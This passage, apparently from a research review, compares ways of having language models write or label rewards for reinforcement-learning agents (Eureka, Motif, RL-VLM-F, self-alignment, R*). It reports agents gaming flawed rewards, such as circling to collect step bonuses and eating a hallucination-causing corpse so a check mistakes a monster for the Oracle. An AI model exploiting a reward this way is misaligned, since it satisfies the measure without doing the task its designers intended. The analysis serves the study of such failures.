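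Human-written rewards also leave things out. The benchmark's human-written reward scored 0.08 on the package task, and over all four humanoid tasks the human-written rewards averaged 0.25 for following the instruction, with a success rate of 8%. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, Eureka's rewards got a rating of 0.87, close to the 0.95 for Lee and colleagues' system. One likely reason is that there are fewer ways to complete a short task badly.

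### Comparing rewards on a half-trained agent

A test can also rank rewards wrongly even when its score measures the right thing. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis, because its usefulness depends on what the agent can already do. For example, a robot arm learning to open a cabinet learns nothing from a reward for pulling the handle if it never reaches the handle. A reward for approaching the handle helps at first, but later it may keep the arm hovering nearby.

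Their test starts from an agent partway through training. They save its policy, its value estimates and the state of the training algorithm, and make one copy for each candidate reward. Each copy trains briefly on its own reward, and then they score all the copies with the same measure of task success. The winner is

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{k}\; \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z, r_k, L)\big)$$

where $z$ is the saved agent, $r_k$ is a candidate reward and $L$ is the length of the extra training. The copies share a history, so differences in their early luck can't decide the result. Chance still plays a part in the extra training, so Wu and colleagues repeat the test. They call a comparison informative if the same reward wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01.

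The cabinet task test compared three hand-written rewards at four points in training (500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000), with four lengths of extra training from 50 to 400 updates. Only five of the 16 combinations were informative. None of these were at 500, and the reward that won most often at that point never ranked first later. At 1,000, with at least 200 updates of extra training, one reward won every repeat by about 0.09.

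Rankings were therefore unreliable while the agent was weak, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but they didn't become steadily more reliable as it improved. At 1,500, one reward won the tests with 50 and 100 updates and another won the test with 400, and all three results counted as informative. At 2,000, none did. The ranking depends on the number of updates in the test as well as on the agent's skill.

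This is a problem for any search that drops candidates early to save compute. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes *ORSO*, which gives less training to rewards that do badly at first. On the cabinet task, an early cut could have removed the reward that the agent would need later. However, Wu and colleagues did not test the full ORSO system, and its repeated checks might correct some of these mistakes.

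### Does a warm-up help?

If one reward is best early in training and another is best later, the obvious remedy is to switch between them. Wu and colleagues trained agents on an easy early reward for a fixed warm-up, then changed to a reward closer to the real task. They tested this with the hand-written rewards and with two sets written by a language model, one lightly curated by the researchers and one only minimally filtered. Peak success is the best score during training, and final success is the score at the end. Each row of the table averages eight seeds.

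| Rewards | Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Final reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Hand-written | Same, with extra training to match the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Hand-written | Warm-up of 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Hand-written | Warm-up of 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| LLM-written, lightly curated | No warm-up | 0.145 | not given |
| LLM-written, lightly curated | Warm-up of 50 | 0.207 | not given |
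| LLM-written, minimally filtered | No warm-up | 0.211 | not given |
| LLM-written, minimally filtered | Warm-up of 50 | 0.639 | not given |

The 50 most likely refers to training epochs, which are rounds of collecting data and updating the agent. Wu and colleagues give no unit next to the main results, but they label the switching times as epochs in a separate comparison of switching methods. In that comparison, a direct switch at epoch 50 peaked at 0.185, again over eight seeds, which is less than half of the 0.389 in the main results for what looks like the same schedule.

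Such a gap is less surprising given how much results varied between seeds. When agents trained with the final reward from the start, peak success ranged from 0 to 0.689. The warm-up did better on five of the eight seeds and worse on three, and the difference in peak success is not significant (p = 0.305). Much of that difference also disappears when the agent without a warm-up gets as much extra training as the tests used. The gain in final success is better supported, since the extra training did not improve final success, but 0.163 is still a poor result for an agent that had reached 0.389.

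The spread also matters for Eureka-style searches, because a single training run per candidate is a weak basis for choosing between two rewards on this task.

No single schedule was best for every set of rewards. Wu and colleagues used three seeds to choose a schedule for each set and tested it on the other five. On the three selection seeds, the warm-up did better for the hand-written and minimally filtered sets, and training without one did better for the lightly curated set. On the five held-out seeds, the warm-up scored 0.800 for the minimally filtered set. For the lightly curated set, the paper gives two different scores for training without a warm-up, 0.298 and 0.125. If these runs are among the eight that average 0.145, only 0.125 is arithmetically possible.

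Other tasks revealed little difference between the schedules. Every schedule reached the maximum score at balancing a ball and stayed near zero at stacking cubes. Wu and colleagues also tried three programs that decide during training when to switch rewards. On the cabinet task, their peak scores ranged from 0.051 to 0.113, below that of the agent that never switched. The copying test is more convincing as a warning about early rankings than as a way to automate the choice.

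### Code that doesn't fit the environment

Some rewards never get as far as a ranking. Wu and colleagues had a language model generate 321 rewards for three tasks, and all of them parsed as code, but 36 failed when executed. The failure rate varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Rewards generated | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cabinet | 105 | 10 |
| Balancing a ball | 108 | 23 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 108 | 3 |

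Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined errors in the reward code. Their main tasks are small grid worlds. In the one they study most, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote additional rewards from a short description. Some used data fields that the environment's documentation didn't mention, and some used the wrong numbers for actions, so a bonus meant for one action went to another.

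These errors depended on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues listed all seven actions, the three parts of each observation and every available field in the prompt, none of the rewards contained an undocumented field or an invalid action number. This held for Haiku, the much larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two tasks with ten seeds each. Models therefore seem to invent variables mostly because the prompt lacks documentation, at least in an environment this small. This check can't catch every misunderstanding, because a reward can use a valid number for the wrong action.

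The other common fault was a term on the wrong scale. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1, the most the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. They describe it as recurring but don't report how many of the rewards had it.

Across ten seeds, rewards written in a single attempt gave 58% success on the key-and-door task, compared with 2% for no additional reward and 100% for a hand-written one. The standard deviation was 47 points, so most runs must have ended close to either 0% or 100%. To find the source of this spread, Wang and colleagues crossed five rewards with five training seeds. They attribute 96% of the variance to the choice of reward, with an interval from 66% to 100%. On the cabinet task, by contrast, the same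 reward gave wildly different results from one seed to the next. Asking the model for another reward is therefore a sensible response to failure on the key-and-door task, but on the cabinet task it would make sense to run the same reward again first.

An additional reward can also make an agent perform worse. In a grid world where the agent has to cross a gap in a strip of lava, the success rate was 64% with no additional reward and 38% with one that a language model wrote in a single attempt.

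Wang and colleagues then gave the model feedback after short training runs. If the average reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%, the program warned of possible reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the reward was too weak. With up to three revisions, success rose to 98% on the key-and-door task and from 31% to 87% on a harder task with a corridor of rooms.

The warnings may have contributed little. The prompt for revisions also included a fixed list of common mistakes. With that list but no warnings, success was 88% and 71%, compared with 69% and 12% with only the raw numbers. In a smaller test with three seeds, turning off the reward-hacking warning raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%, which suggests that some of those warnings were false alarms. An agent halfway through learning can easily have high reward and low success because it has mastered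 the early steps but not the last one.

This resembles the difficulty that Wu and colleagues found with weak agents. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the trial runs from 300 to 500 episodes, success on the corridor task fell from 49% to 40%, but with 800 episodes it reached 100%. Each figure comes from only three seeds.

### Which faults a test run exposes

Running the code exposes a missing field if the program crashes. A short training run exposes reward flooding, because the reward climbs while success stays low. It usually exposes a bonus attached to the wrong action for the same reason. Detecting either fault requires a measure of success separate from the reward. Training also exposes a reward that is too hard for an untrained policy to learn from, but a short run or a single seed may identify the wrong candidate as faulty. More seeds and longer runs make this error less likely.

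A larger search doesn't prevent jerky motion or a thrown package when the test score counts only arrivals. It may make these problems worse, because it has more chances to find a fast, rough solution that scores slightly higher. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Eureka used the same model and compute as their system and still produced a robot that threw the box.

They also tested which part of their system improved the results, using the package task and a task in which a robot arm plugs in a charger. They started with a version of Eureka that carries trained agents over between rounds, then added feedback from a model that watches videos. The average rating for following the instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83. GPT-5 could evidently write the missing terms once the feedback mentioned the fault. In the package task, it multiplied the reward for forward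 motion by the contact value of whichever hand was pressing less, so a robot that pushed with one hand or its torso got no reward for moving the box.

Checking a force limit still requires a force measurement, since force is hardly visible in video. A language model could write the test as well as the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that derives its own performance measures from a description of the system and the objective. The designer then doesn't have to write the score, but if the description doesn't mention that the object is fragile, the model has to account for this without being told, just as it would when writing the reward.

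A wrong weight in the fitness function goes undetected in the same way, because the search favors rewards that share the error. Measuring a fault also doesn't determine how much it should count. A developer who had the students' full table would still have to choose between 93% success at carrying and 52% success with less than half the jerk.

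## Code, scores and preferences compared in four environments

A developer who can't say how many points a jerky movement should cost may still be able to say which of two runs is better. Language models can answer that kind of question too, so they can serve as labellers as well as programmers. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model:

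- Code: the model writes a program that computes the reward from quantities in the observation.
- Direct score: the model reads one observation and rates progress from 0 to 5, and the agent receives this number as its reward.
- Preferences: the model reads two observations and picks the one that shows more progress, or neither. A neural network fitted to many such labels then scores single observations.
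- Similarity: an encoder turns the observation and a description of the goal into two lists of numbers, and the reward is higher the more closely the lists point in the same direction.

The fit for preferences uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward for a single observation in place of the return of a whole run.

The agent observes text in MiniWob-Hard, Wordle and NetHack, and camera images in MetaWorld. MiniWob-Hard is a set of five short web tasks, such as ticking the right boxes or playing tic-tac-toe, in which the agent reads the page's HTML. In Wordle, the agent guesses a hidden word from coloured hints about each letter. NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and winning it takes tens of thousands of steps or more. In MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal or sweep a cube into a hole.

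Klissarov and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to judge the text and PaliGemma, a small Google model, to judge the images. They trained agents on the resulting rewards alone, with no reward from the environment, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones exist now.

### Preferences worked everywhere, code only with help

Only preferences produced useful rewards in all four environments. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short and vary little, but they fell well behind on NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. The results for code depended heavily on whether the environment supplied symbolic features, meaning named quantities such as the position of a drawer handle.

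Klissarov and colleagues also compared the preference-fitted rewards with human-designed ones. Averaged over the four environments, agents scored 89.93 with preference-fitted rewards and 86.3 with human-designed rewards. However, the preference-fitted average includes a robot result from a version of PaliGemma that the team had fine-tuned, or trained further, on images from the task. Fine-tuning raised success on the sweeping task from 15% to 60%. If all tasks and environments count equally, that increase adds almost 4 points to the overall average, which is more than the 3.63-point lead. The team claims only that these rewards are in the same range as human-designed ones.

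A follow-up test on MetaWorld examined what reward code needs in order to catch up.

| Reward | Model | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code, from state readings | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code, from state readings | Llama 3 70B | Expert knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| Code, from state readings | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
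| Code, from state readings | GPT-4o | Expert knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Preferences, from images | PaliGemma | Not stated | 72% |

The three high figures have standard errors between 6 and 8 points, so they are about level. Code reached that level only with both a stronger model and outside help. According to the 2025 conference version of the study, the code was also updated while the agent interacted with the environment.

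The preference method may have had help in this test as well. The 72% was probably measured after fine-tuning, because if it is an average over the same three tasks, 15% on sweeping would limit it to 71.7% even with perfect results on the other two. GPT-4o wrote the captions for that fine-tuning, so the small model would have depended on the stronger one too.

The need for the strongest available model is the part of this result most likely to be out of date, since recent studies of reward code use models such as Claude Opus 5. The need for usable quantities depends less on the model. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that code needs a state it can interpret, and that it's unclear how a short program would use free text such as NetHack's messages.

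### Motif: preferences between game messages

The method for NetHack comes from an earlier system, described by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*. About 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens show a short message such as "The door opens." Motif takes pairs of these messages from recorded games, and Llama 2 picks the better message in each pair or declines to choose. A network fitted to the labels gives each message a score $r_\phi$, and the agent receives

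$$r = \frac{r_\phi(\text{message})}{N(\text{message})^{\beta}}$$

if the score is above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta = 3$, the value that Klissarov and colleagues give in the 2024 comparison, the second appearance of a message earns an eighth as much as the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this division, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by repeating one event.

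An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon, where the monsters get more dangerous, while the Motif agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Training on both rewards together gave the highest score. One likely reason is that Llama 2 ranks messages higher when they describe events that lead to progress later, such as an opening door, so the agent is rewarded before it scores any points. The same effect appeared in a small grid world in the 2024 comparison. The fitted reward rose when the agent picked up a key and again when it opened a door, and the agent learned the task in a fraction of the steps it needed with a reward only at the goal.

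However, the recorded games came from agents trained on the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that this assumes the kind of workable reward the method is supposed to replace, and that it adds a billion steps of play before the agent's own training starts.

Motif's best-known failure was on a task that gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained with Motif's reward added to the task reward were counted as successful about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and the task's program counted a success whenever a nearby character looked like the Oracle.

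The Motif team calls this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour alone. The flaw was in the task reward, which checked what was on the screen. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, probably because they couldn't survive the thousands of turns it takes. Adding Motif's reward made agents capable enough to exploit that flaw, much as larger networks did in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

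A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning removed the behaviour, and the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. This is reassuring about that one task, but it also means that a designer can't easily predict behaviour from the wording of a prompt. The same rewording made no significant difference to the game score.

### RL-VLM-F: preferences between images

The three robot tasks in the 2024 comparison come from *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which used vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The system stores images of the agent's behavior during training and picks random pairs. Google's Gemini-Pro first describes and compares the two images in words, then picks the one closer to the goal or reports no difference. The system discards pairs with no reported difference, fits a reward network to the rest, and recalculates the rewards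 for all the agent's stored experience.

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this on seven tasks: balancing a pole, the three robot tasks, and three with soft materials or liquid (folding cloth, straightening rope and moving a glass of water). They used GPT-4V for the cloth task because Gemini-Pro did badly on it. On every task, agents trained from preferences did better than agents trained on direct scores from 0 to 1 or on either of two image-similarity rewards. On all but the cloth task, they also did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward function. They did better on sweeping, possibly because the benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole.

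Wrong labels and refusals to choose were more common when the two images showed similar progress, which is roughly the pattern the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

For the robot tasks, the team made the arm invisible in the images to focus the model on the object. This probably helps with labelling, but it prevents the reward from capturing how the arm moves. An agent that swings the arm violently to get the cube into the hole looks the same as a careful one if the cube takes the same path.

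### Is comparing easier?

Preferences plausibly succeed because comparing is easier for a model than writing code or giving scores. Writing reward code requires knowing which quantities the environment provides, what values they take and how much each should count. Direct scoring requires using the scale consistently over thousands of separate answers. Comparing only requires putting two observations in order, and the fitting routine works out the scale. The Motif team says it based its design on the idea that evaluating is often easier than generating.

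Klissarov and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the effects of the agent's actions. Given the current observation and an action, the model had to produce the next observation. It was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% on Wordle and never on NetHack. They left out MetaWorld because the models can't generate images. The model also did poorly on an easier version in which it chose between the real next observation and a random one.

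Learning from preferences still worked in all three environments. A model can therefore give useful preference labels without being able to predict what happens next, because the agent learns the effects of its actions by trial and error. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks, where prediction was also most accurate.

The models' poor predictions support the idea that judging is easier than acting, but they don't show that comparing is easier than scoring. A model that scores an observation doesn't have to predict anything either, so poor prediction can't explain why direct scores fell behind. The 0% on NetHack also comes from a strict test, because the game includes random events and even an expert player couldn't write out the next screen exactly.

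Some evidence suggests that judging messages one at a time can work as well as comparing them. Zheng and colleagues had a small version of Llama 3.1 label individual NetHack messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent trained. A classifier fitted to these labels did as well as a network fitted to comparisons. It needed no recorded games and matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. A lookup table of labelled messages came close. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a review of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls the performance of these simpler methods surprisingly strong. Zheng and colleagues suspect that comparisons would help more later in the game, where messages are more varied.

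The robot result in the 2024 comparison is also less clear than it looks, because the preferences seem to come from two yes-or-no judgements rather than a direct comparison. The printed preference prompt has PaliGemma judge whether one image satisfies the task, then whether the other does. In the competing method, the answer is a number from 0 to 5, so the result may reflect the wording of the question more than the effect of comparing images.

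Some of the trouble with scores comes from training the reward network. In the drawer task, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that a network trained on direct scores gave 0 to every image. Early in training the drawer is nearly always shut, so most scores are 0, and a network that always predicts 0 makes few errors. With comparisons, the network is trained to rate one image in a pair above the other, so it can't fit the data by giving every image the same score.

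Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, train agents using a vision-language model's ratings, such as "bad", "average" and "good". Their system includes examples of every rating level in each training batch and uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. In their tests it beat earlier methods based on vision-language models. They argue that comparisons waste queries because each label carries little information and models sometimes label one of two equally bad attempts as better.

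Whether absolute or relative rewards work better may depend on the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines the two. It reports that absolute rewards are effective when overall progress is well defined, while relative rewards are more robust when states are ambiguous, repeat in cycles or lie on a long path to the goal.

### Where preferences failed

Klissarov and colleagues tried to replace Motif's message count with a better prompt. They showed the language model pairs of sequences instead of single observations and asked it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked about as well as the count, but only under two conditions.

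The labels had to be gathered while the agent trained. When the team collected them once in advance, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behaviour kept changing and led it into situations that the labelled data didn't cover, where the reward network's outputs were unreliable. The network also needed the recent history as input. With only the current observation, it couldn't distinguish the first appearance of a message from the fiftieth, and performance was just as bad. Motif used labels from recorded games and took only the current message as input, but its count supplied the missing history.

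The first of these failures is relevant to whether preferences can be used without running the agent. It doesn't settle the question, because a neural network that reads game text can go wrong on unfamiliar input in far more ways than a reward with a few weights on known features.

The other failures came from gaps in the language model's knowledge. On the sweeping task, PaliGemma's labels led to the 15% success rate mentioned above. PaliGemma also assigned low probability to accurate captions of the images, which suggests that it didn't recognise what they showed. Fine-tuning it on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o considerably improved the agent's success rate and barely affected PaliGemma's results on general tests of image understanding.

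The team changed what the colours mean in Wordle. Under the normal rules, the reward fitted to Llama 3's labels correlated almost perfectly with how good each position is for a near-optimal player. Under the new rules the correlation was very poor, but it recovered when the prompt included hints about the change. Preference labels can fail to reflect how the environment works, just as reward code can use the wrong number for an action, and better documentation fixes both problems. Faulty labels don't cause a crash, however, so a designer might not notice them.

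### Later comparisons with newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison in all four environments with newer models. The conference version adds tests of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models, but only ones from 2024.

Much of the recent work on robots uses models trained to evaluate robot behaviour. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select good ones. Scores within a run were less reliable because they tended to track elapsed time rather than the state of the task. An agent trained on such scores at every step could earn reward for continuing to act without making progress on the task.

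The robot experiments in *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) come closest to repeating the 2024 comparison. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write code and Gemini 2.0 Flash to label images, with three training runs per task. Their seven MetaWorld tasks include the three from 2024, so those three can be averaged separately.

| Reward | Success on all seven tasks | Success on the three 2024 tasks |
|---|---|---|
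| Code (Eureka) | 75.5% | 95.3% |
| Code (Text2Reward) | 74.2% | 96.2% |
| Preferences between images (RL-VLM-F) | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| Ratings of images (Luu and colleagues) | 37.0% | 68.2% |
| Image similarity (CLIP) | 4.8% | 0.4% |

The code methods beat the preference method here, but they had much more help. Both received the environment's source code. Eureka also had its usual trial runs and task score, and Text2Reward had feedback from the researchers. The preference method had only a task description and images, though it used 5,000 labels per task. The result fits the 2024 finding that code does well when it has the right quantities and enough help. It also goes against Luu and colleagues' claim that ratings beat comparisons.

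Success rates differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Learning from preferences had a 0% success rate at pressing a button, compared with 66.7% and 88.0% for the code methods. When the robot had to hit a nail with the head of a hammer and not the handle, the success rate was 72.7% with preferences and about 33% with code. Preferences also worked better than code on all three tasks with soft materials or liquid, though only slightly for rope and water. The simulated cloth has 1,600 particles, and it is much easier to see whether a cloth is neatly folded than to write a formula for neatness.

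Ni and colleagues tried stronger models in each half of their system on the hammer task. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the code half's success rate only from 54.0% to 54.7%. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the preference half's success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%. With one task and so few runs, this is weak evidence that better models improve preference labels more than code. Combining the halves made a much bigger difference. The full system, which adds a preference-fitted reward to one written as code, averaged 99.0% on the seven MetaWorld tasks with the original, cheaper models.

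## Written reward terms corrected by preferences: self-alignment, R* and reward repair

Ni and colleagues' system adds a second reward, fitted to preferences, to the written one. Preferences can also correct the written reward directly. The agent trains on the written reward, a labeller ranks the resulting runs, and a fitting routine changes the reward where its ranking differs from the labeller's.

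This division of labour suits language models, which can identify that a robot has to reach a peg before lifting it but have little basis for deciding whether reaching should have a weight of 1 or 70. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) gives an example from Yu and colleagues' system, in which the language model set a four-legged robot's target body height to 0.3 metres. When prompted for a reason, the model produced the answer that the number was arbitrary and should be adjusted to the robot's design.

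### Self-alignment

In Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 breaks a task into steps, lists what the robot should do and avoid at each step, and turns the lists into a Python reward function. Every number in the function must be an adjustable argument, and in the printed examples most of them start at 1.

The agent then trains on this reward, and the system pauses training at regular intervals to check the reward (every 10,000 steps on six of the nine tasks). At each check, it collects five runs from the current policy. If the training algorithm stores past experience, the system adds five older runs, chosen to cover the range from low to high reward. It describes each run in a line of text that gives the value of every reward feature at the last step. GPT-4 groups the runs by the stage of the task they reached, ranks them within each stage, and puts the later stages first.

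The system also ranks the runs by the current reward and compares the two rankings. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Every pair on which the rankings disagree goes into the data, along with an equal number on which they agree, so that the fit doesn't break what the reward already gets right. GPT-4's ranking counts as correct throughout. The update looks for weights $w$ with a high posterior probability:

$$P(w \mid D) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{(A \succ B)\in D} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G_A - G_B)}}$$

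This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra constant $\beta$, set to 0.9, for the labeller's reliability. The prior $P(w)$ is uniform over an allowed range, so the best weights are those in that range that minimise the cross-entropy loss. Zeng and colleagues search by random sampling because code written by a language model can take any form and may have no usable gradient. The system accepts new weights only if they reduce the number of disagreements. If several sets do equally well, it chooses the one closest to the current weights.

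### Correcting a number in the peg task

One task is to insert a peg into a hole. Zeng and colleagues report the readings from six runs, and two are enough to illustrate the update.

| Run | Robot holds the peg | Hand to peg | Peg to hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.211 | 0.122 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.091 | 0.317 |

GPT-4 ranked run 3 above run 1 because the robot had picked up the peg, even though the peg was further from the hole. Suppose, with made-up weights, that the reward subtracts the hand's distance from the peg, adds 0.1 for holding the peg, and subtracts twice the peg's distance from the hole. Run 1, in which the robot never picked up the peg, then scores −0.46, higher than run 3's −0.62. Raising the bonus for holding the peg from 0.1 to 1 increases run 3's score to 0.28, so the order matches GPT-4's.

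If the two rankings agree but the agent's success rate is below a threshold (50% or 10%, depending on the training algorithm), the system asks GPT-4 which weights to change. In a printed answer for the peg task, GPT-4 recommended less weight on approaching the peg, the same bonus for holding it, and more weight on moving it to the hole and lining it up. GPT-4 gave values to four decimal places, such as 183.3966, but the system uses only the direction of each change. It then searches in that direction from the current weight for a value that creates no new disagreements between the rankings.

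That last check is useful because GPT-4's advice isn't always sensible. In another printed answer, it recommended more weight on approaching the peg, although it also said the robot was already holding the peg in most of the runs.

With GPT-4's original numbers, agents almost never inserted the peg or picked up a cube. On five of six tasks, agents trained with the updated numbers did about as well as agents trained on the expert-written reward. On the sixth, pushing a swivel chair to a target, the updates raised success from 61% to 84%, while agents trained on the expert's reward peaked at 35%. The updates also improved rewards written by Text2Reward, so the gains don't depend on Zeng and colleagues' own prompts.

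### How much the rankings contributed

Zeng and colleagues tested the two kinds of update separately, using five seeds for each result. The table gives success rates for two of the tasks.

| Task | Fixed weights | Ranking updates only | Directional advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cabinet door | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The cabinet task left almost no room for improvement. On the chair task, the ranking updates added 5 points, with standard deviations of about 15 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the advice generally helps more than the rankings. The advice depends on a measured success rate, which also determines when training can stop. Someone therefore still has to define success, even though the method needs no human labels.

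The learned weights also keep changing as the agent improves. In the cube task, they first emphasise approaching the cube, then grasping it, then carrying it to the goal. Early runs differ mainly in how close the hand gets to the cube, so comparing them reveals little about the other weights. Zeng and colleagues caution that an agent trained only on the final weights may do worse than one trained on the whole sequence. The weights work partly as a training schedule, like the early and late rewards that Wu and colleagues tested on the cabinet task, so the final values are not an estimate of how much the designer cares about each term.

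The comparison with Eureka covers three tasks. Both methods reached 100% success at opening a cabinet. Self-alignment scored 100% at pushing a door and 94.54% at opening scissors, while Eureka scored 0% and 0.24%. Self-alignment also used far less language-model text. However, Eureka compared its candidates after only five epochs of training, and Zeng and colleagues observe that these tasks often need hundreds or thousands of epochs before success visibly improves. Eureka therefore had almost no information for choosing among candidates, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform with full training runs.

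GPT-4 also made mistakes in its rankings. It ranked a hand 0.0168 from the drawer lower than one 0.0205 away, apparently because the difference was small. When the instruction was to "open the cabinet drawer", GPT-4 treated opening as a yes-or-no condition and ranked a drawer open by 0.0088 higher than one open by 0.0651, because the hand was better aligned. Adding "as much as possible" to the instruction fixed this. Each description covers only the last step, so the method can't judge how the robot got there.

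### R*: separate searches for structure and numbers

Self-alignment keeps GPT-4's first draft of the code and changes only its numbers. R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) changes the numbers and also searches for better code.

R* keeps a population of reward functions and divides each into modules, such as a term for reaching and a term for lifting. A language model rewrites functions from this population, and a crossover step, which Eureka lacks, builds new ones by exchanging whole modules between two existing functions. A good lifting term can therefore survive even if it first appeared in an otherwise poor reward function.

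A second stage adjusts the reward's parameters to fit preference data. To produce that data, the language model writes several critic functions, programs that compare two short segments of a run and pick the better one. According to a plain-language summary of R*, a label counts only if at least three of five critics agree.

Requiring three of five critics to agree can filter out doubtful pairs only if critics are able to call a tie, because otherwise at least three would always pick the same segment. Even without ties, a majority vote can improve the labels. If each critic were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Critics written by one model from one task description probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

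Critics written as code have some practical advantages over GPT-4's rankings in self-alignment. Once written, they can label any number of segments at almost no cost, and they compare close values such as 0.0168 and 0.0205 correctly. They can also use the movement within a segment, whereas the text descriptions contain only the final readings.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some support for separating the search for a reward's structure from the search for its coefficients. It attributes the small gains from later rounds of revision to the fact that most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients and rarely change the structure. If so, Eureka-style systems use many full training runs to tune coefficients that a fitting routine could tune with data from earlier runs.

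*MLREF* also separates modules from weights, on the grounds that weights chosen by the language model alone are inconsistent from one round to the next. It uses no preference labels. Part of each module's weight comes from the language model, and part from how closely the module's reward tracked the agent's performance during training. The second part could reduce the weight of safety terms. For example, if agents first succeed by pushing hard, a penalty for contact force grows as success rises, and the negative correlation would reduce its weight.

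### R* against Eureka

Li, Hao and colleagues tested R* on eight robot manipulation tasks. Agents learned faster and reached higher final success with R*'s rewards than with Eureka's. R*'s rewards also outperformed the human-designed ones.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) later compared the two systems on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands and got the opposite result. Each system could try 128 rewards, and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the code for both. The figures are the best success rates found.

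| Task | R* | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a cup | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Lifting underarm | 0.918 | 0.889 |
| Closing a door | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Handing over an object | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| Grasping and placing | 0.339 | 0.527 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.352 | 0.529 |
| Opening a bottle cap | 0.434 | 0.873 |
| Using a kettle | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Catching underarm | 0.850 | 0.676 |
| Catching side by side | 0.000 | 0.558 |
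| Average | 0.640 | 0.792 |

R* came first on four tasks and Eureka on six. R*'s complete failure on the side-by-side catching task explains part of the gap, but without that task R* still averages 0.711 and Eureka 0.818. Some runs stopped before using all 128 attempts, which may have affected individual scores.

Li, Tan and Wang were testing their own system, which averaged 0.918, so they had less reason to get the best performance from R*. They also used a different language model and mostly different tasks. The two results make it hard to claim that fitting the parameters to critics' labels generally beats Eureka's plain revisions, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the fitting stage, because R* also differs from Eureka in how it searches for structure.

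Preferences play a narrower role in R* than in self-alignment. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, R* still ranks its finished rewards by benchmark score. The critics help find numbers that lead to a high score, but the score defines the goal, as in Eureka.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

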